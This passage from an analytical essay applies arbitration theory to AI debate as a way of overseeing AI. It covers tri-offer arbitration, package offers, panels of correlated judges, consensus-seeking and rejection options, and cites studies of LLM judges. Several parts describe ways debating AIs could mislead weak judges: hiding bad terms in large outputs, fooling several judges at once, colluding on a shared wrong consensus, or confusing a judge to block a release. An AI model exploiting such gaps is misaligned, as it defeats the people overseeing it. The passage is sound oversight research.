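*Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014) describes tri-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator may choose either side's offer or a neutral fact-finder's recommendation. Suppose the fact-finder recommends the correct figure of 100 and both sides know this. The owner now has to beat 100 instead of the city's low offer, so its best demand is about 115, the same as its reply to an honest city. By the same reasoning, the city offers 85.

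Adding the neutral proposal widens the gap between the two sides' offers from 25 to 30, but an unbiased judge picks the neutral proposal 55% of the time, and the typical error falls from 12.5 to 10.1. But the neutral proposal hardly helps if the judge has a bias of 15 in the owner's favour. The owner then asks for about 128 and wins 55% of the time, and the average award is still about 115.

According to Deck and colleagues, tri-offer arbitration did not substantially increase settlements in the laboratory. Non-binding recommendations have worked better. Dickinson reports that they drew the final positions together and reduced disputes, even in an experiment where the arbitrator then ignored them. A neutral recommendation probably helps by correcting the parties' overconfidence. An AI that has learned a judge's habits over thousands of debates probably has less overconfidence to correct.

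In AI debate, a neutral proposal is hard to obtain. A third copy of the debaters' model may share their errors, and if developers reward it for being chosen, it too competes for the judge's approval. The neutral proposal would have to come from a person or from a model whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict.

### Whole packages or separate issues

Powers compares the whole-package and issue-by-issue rules for a dispute over two issues that both sides value equally, such as pay and injury compensation in the same units. The judge's ideal awards on the two issues have noise σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. If the judge decides the issues separately, each offer on the first issue lies this far from the centre:

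½ × σ₁ × √(2π)

If the judge chooses a whole package by its straight-line distance from the ideal awards, each offer on each issue lies this far from the centre:

¼ × √[2π × (σ₁² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ + σ₂²)]

If the judge's noise is 10 on each issue, with a correlation of 0.5 between the issues, offers lie 12.5 from the centre when the judge decides each issue separately and 10.9 when the judge chooses between packages. Package offers are more moderate because the judge's variations on one issue partly cancel those on the other. With a correlation of zero, package offers lie 8.9 from the centre. With a correlation of 1, nothing cancels and packages give the same distance as separate decisions.

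Powers also argues that packages encourage settlement because they make the total award riskier. In this example, the standard deviation of the total is only slightly higher with packages (21.7) than with separate decisions (20.5), in which each side may win one issue.

Stevens and others expected packages to have the opposite effect. Powers quotes Tulis, who wrote in 2013 that parties "may be tempted to include outrageous offers" in a package. Powers's result answers this objection only for a judge who examines every term. That judge squares the distance on each issue, so one outrageous term counts heavily against the whole package. A judge who reads only the pay clause can't penalise an outrageous compensation clause, so either side could make that clause as extreme as it liked.

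Much of what an AI produces is a package in this sense. A long report or program contains many separate choices, and an overloaded judge may approve all of them after checking a few. Letting an opponent point to the worst term is one way to keep bad terms from going unnoticed. Deciding each term separately also exposes them, but the result can combine parts that don't belong together, such as half of one program and half of another, so this method suits a list of independent facts better than a design.

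### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges' figures reduces noise, which should bring the offers of award-seeking parties closer together and make honesty cheaper. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each of n judges has noise σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the noise of the average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The table applies this to the land dispute. As before, the bias is in the owner's favour.

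| Judge | Gap between offers | Offers, no bias | Typical error | Offers, bias 15 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25.1 | 87.5 and 112.5 | 12.5 | 102.5 and 127.5 | 19.5 |
| Nine, correlation 0.5 | 18.7 | 90.7 and 109.3 | 9.3 | 105.7 and 124.3 | 17.7 |
| Nine, correlation 0 | 8.4 | 95.8 and 104.2 | 4.2 | 110.8 and 119.2 | 15.6 |

Using nine independent judges cuts the gap between the two offers to a third, and a party that makes an honest offer to an unbiased panel then loses 1.1 points instead of 3.4. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of this improvement disappears, and even an unlimited number of judges would leave a gap of 17.7. Adding judges does not reduce a bias they all share. If nine judges share a bias but are otherwise independent, neither offer is near the truth, because the city's offer rises from 102.5 to 110.8.

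AI judges seem to share many of their mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small language models judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. They then tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, the best single judge 89.55% and the worst jury 88.82%. If the best jury's members had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time.

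That jury included models from two different families, so mixing families was not enough to make the errors independent. The judges could also see the reference answer, which judges overseeing a stronger AI would not have. Laddha and colleagues had groups of three models criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own, and every group did worse than its strongest member working alone. Majority votes among people who had read the same debate added little.

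Developers should measure how often judges make the same mistakes before adding more judges. They can do this on questions with known answers, but judges' mistakes may be more correlated on harder questions, where developers can't check the answers. Training debaters to win a majority of judges could also increase this correlation, because it most rewards arguments that fool several judges at once.

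### Letting the two sides agree

Stevens wanted the parties to settle before reaching the arbitrator. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives two AIs a similar chance to settle. The researchers selected 620 multiple-choice questions on which the AIs disagreed and one was right. For up to five rounds, each AI identified the main point of disagreement, then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker judge read the exchange and gave the final answer.

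The table compares the judges' accuracy with that of the stronger AI in each pair. The last column covers only Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two AIs.

| Method | All questions | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% | 15.9% |
| Debate | 49.2% | 39.5% |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| Two AIs seek agreement | 62.1% | 38.1% |
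| Stronger AI's first answer | 64.6% | 63.6% |

Seeking agreement beat debate by 13 points, but debate did no better here than picking one of the two answers at random. Always accepting the stronger AI's first answer would have done slightly better than either method, though a judge may not know which AI is stronger. A further test balanced the questions so that each AI was right about half the time. Across its 12 settings, accuracy averaged about 59% with agreement and 42% with debate, so seeking agreement did help the AIs find the right answer.

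When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the two AIs, having them seek agreement instead of debate raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from conflict between the AIs, which agreement removes.

The judges mostly endorsed the agreements they were supposed to verify. The AIs reached a consensus in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, accepted 605 of the 607 consensus answers it saw. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the AIs agreed on the right answer. On the hardest set, they agreed on a wrong answer about 60% of the time, even though one of them had started with the right one. The researchers call this an agreement trap. Judges who read two separate arguments did much better on those questions, because the AIs could not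 talk each other out of the right answer. The AIs' stated confidence would have helped little, since it was usually high whether they ended up right or wrong.

These AIs had no reason to deceive anyone. The researchers did not train them and assumed they would follow instructions to seek the truth. If developers rewarded both AIs whenever the judge accepted their consensus, neither would gain by exposing a shared error. Milgrom and Roberts's reason for trusting competition would no longer apply, because the AIs would have the same interest.

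A union and a city have to live with the terms they settle on, so each has a reason to refuse bad ones. Two AIs that agree on the wrong cost of a bridge don't have to pay for it, so their agreement lacks this safeguard. Developers could let the AIs look for agreement first, then reward a separate critic for finding a flaw in it. Critics that were free to agree have already helped some weak judges, but the judge would still need to check any objection the critic raised.

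### Rejecting both proposals

Stevens worried that packages could force a judge to choose between two bad proposals. A judge who can reject both doesn't face that problem. How the option to reject both affects what gets proposed depends on the grounds for rejection.

Suppose the judge can reject both proposals and rejects any figure more than 5 points from its own ideal award, and two AIs are rewarded only if the judge chooses them. If the judge had to choose one, both AIs would propose 100, the median of the judge's possible ideal awards. With the option to reject, the judge would accept 100 only 38% of the time, so each AI would win 19% of the time. If one AI moved to 105, it would win 24% of the time, because the judge sometimes favours a higher figure. The stable proposals are 95 and 105, and each AI then wins 34% of the time. The option to reject therefore moves the proposals apart,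 and an unbiased judge who would otherwise have awarded exactly 100 is now off by 5 or rejects both.

A biased judge with the power to reject both proposals would also use it against honest ones. If the judge's ideal awards centre on 115 and both AIs honestly propose 100, the judge rejects them 86% of the time.

Letting the judge reject both proposals is more useful when rejection depends on a check instead of the judge's own estimate. A judge who finds a false step in each of two proofs should accept neither, even without knowing the answer. In a preliminary test by DeepMind, forcing the judge to choose between two solutions made the judge easier to fool, which also suggests that allowing rejection is useful.

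The consequences of rejecting both offers also affect each side's incentives. If rejection let the city keep the land without paying, the city would have a reason to make an unacceptable offer and attack the owner's. Similarly, if rejection keeps a new program from being released, an AI that wants to block the program only has to confuse the judge. Sending rejected cases to a more careful judge would weaken that incentive, provided the second judge has time to review them.

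Developers would also have to decide how readily the judge rejects proposals. Like the word limits on critics, this is hard to set without knowing the correct answers. A judge who rejects almost nothing still has to choose between two proposals that may both be wrong.
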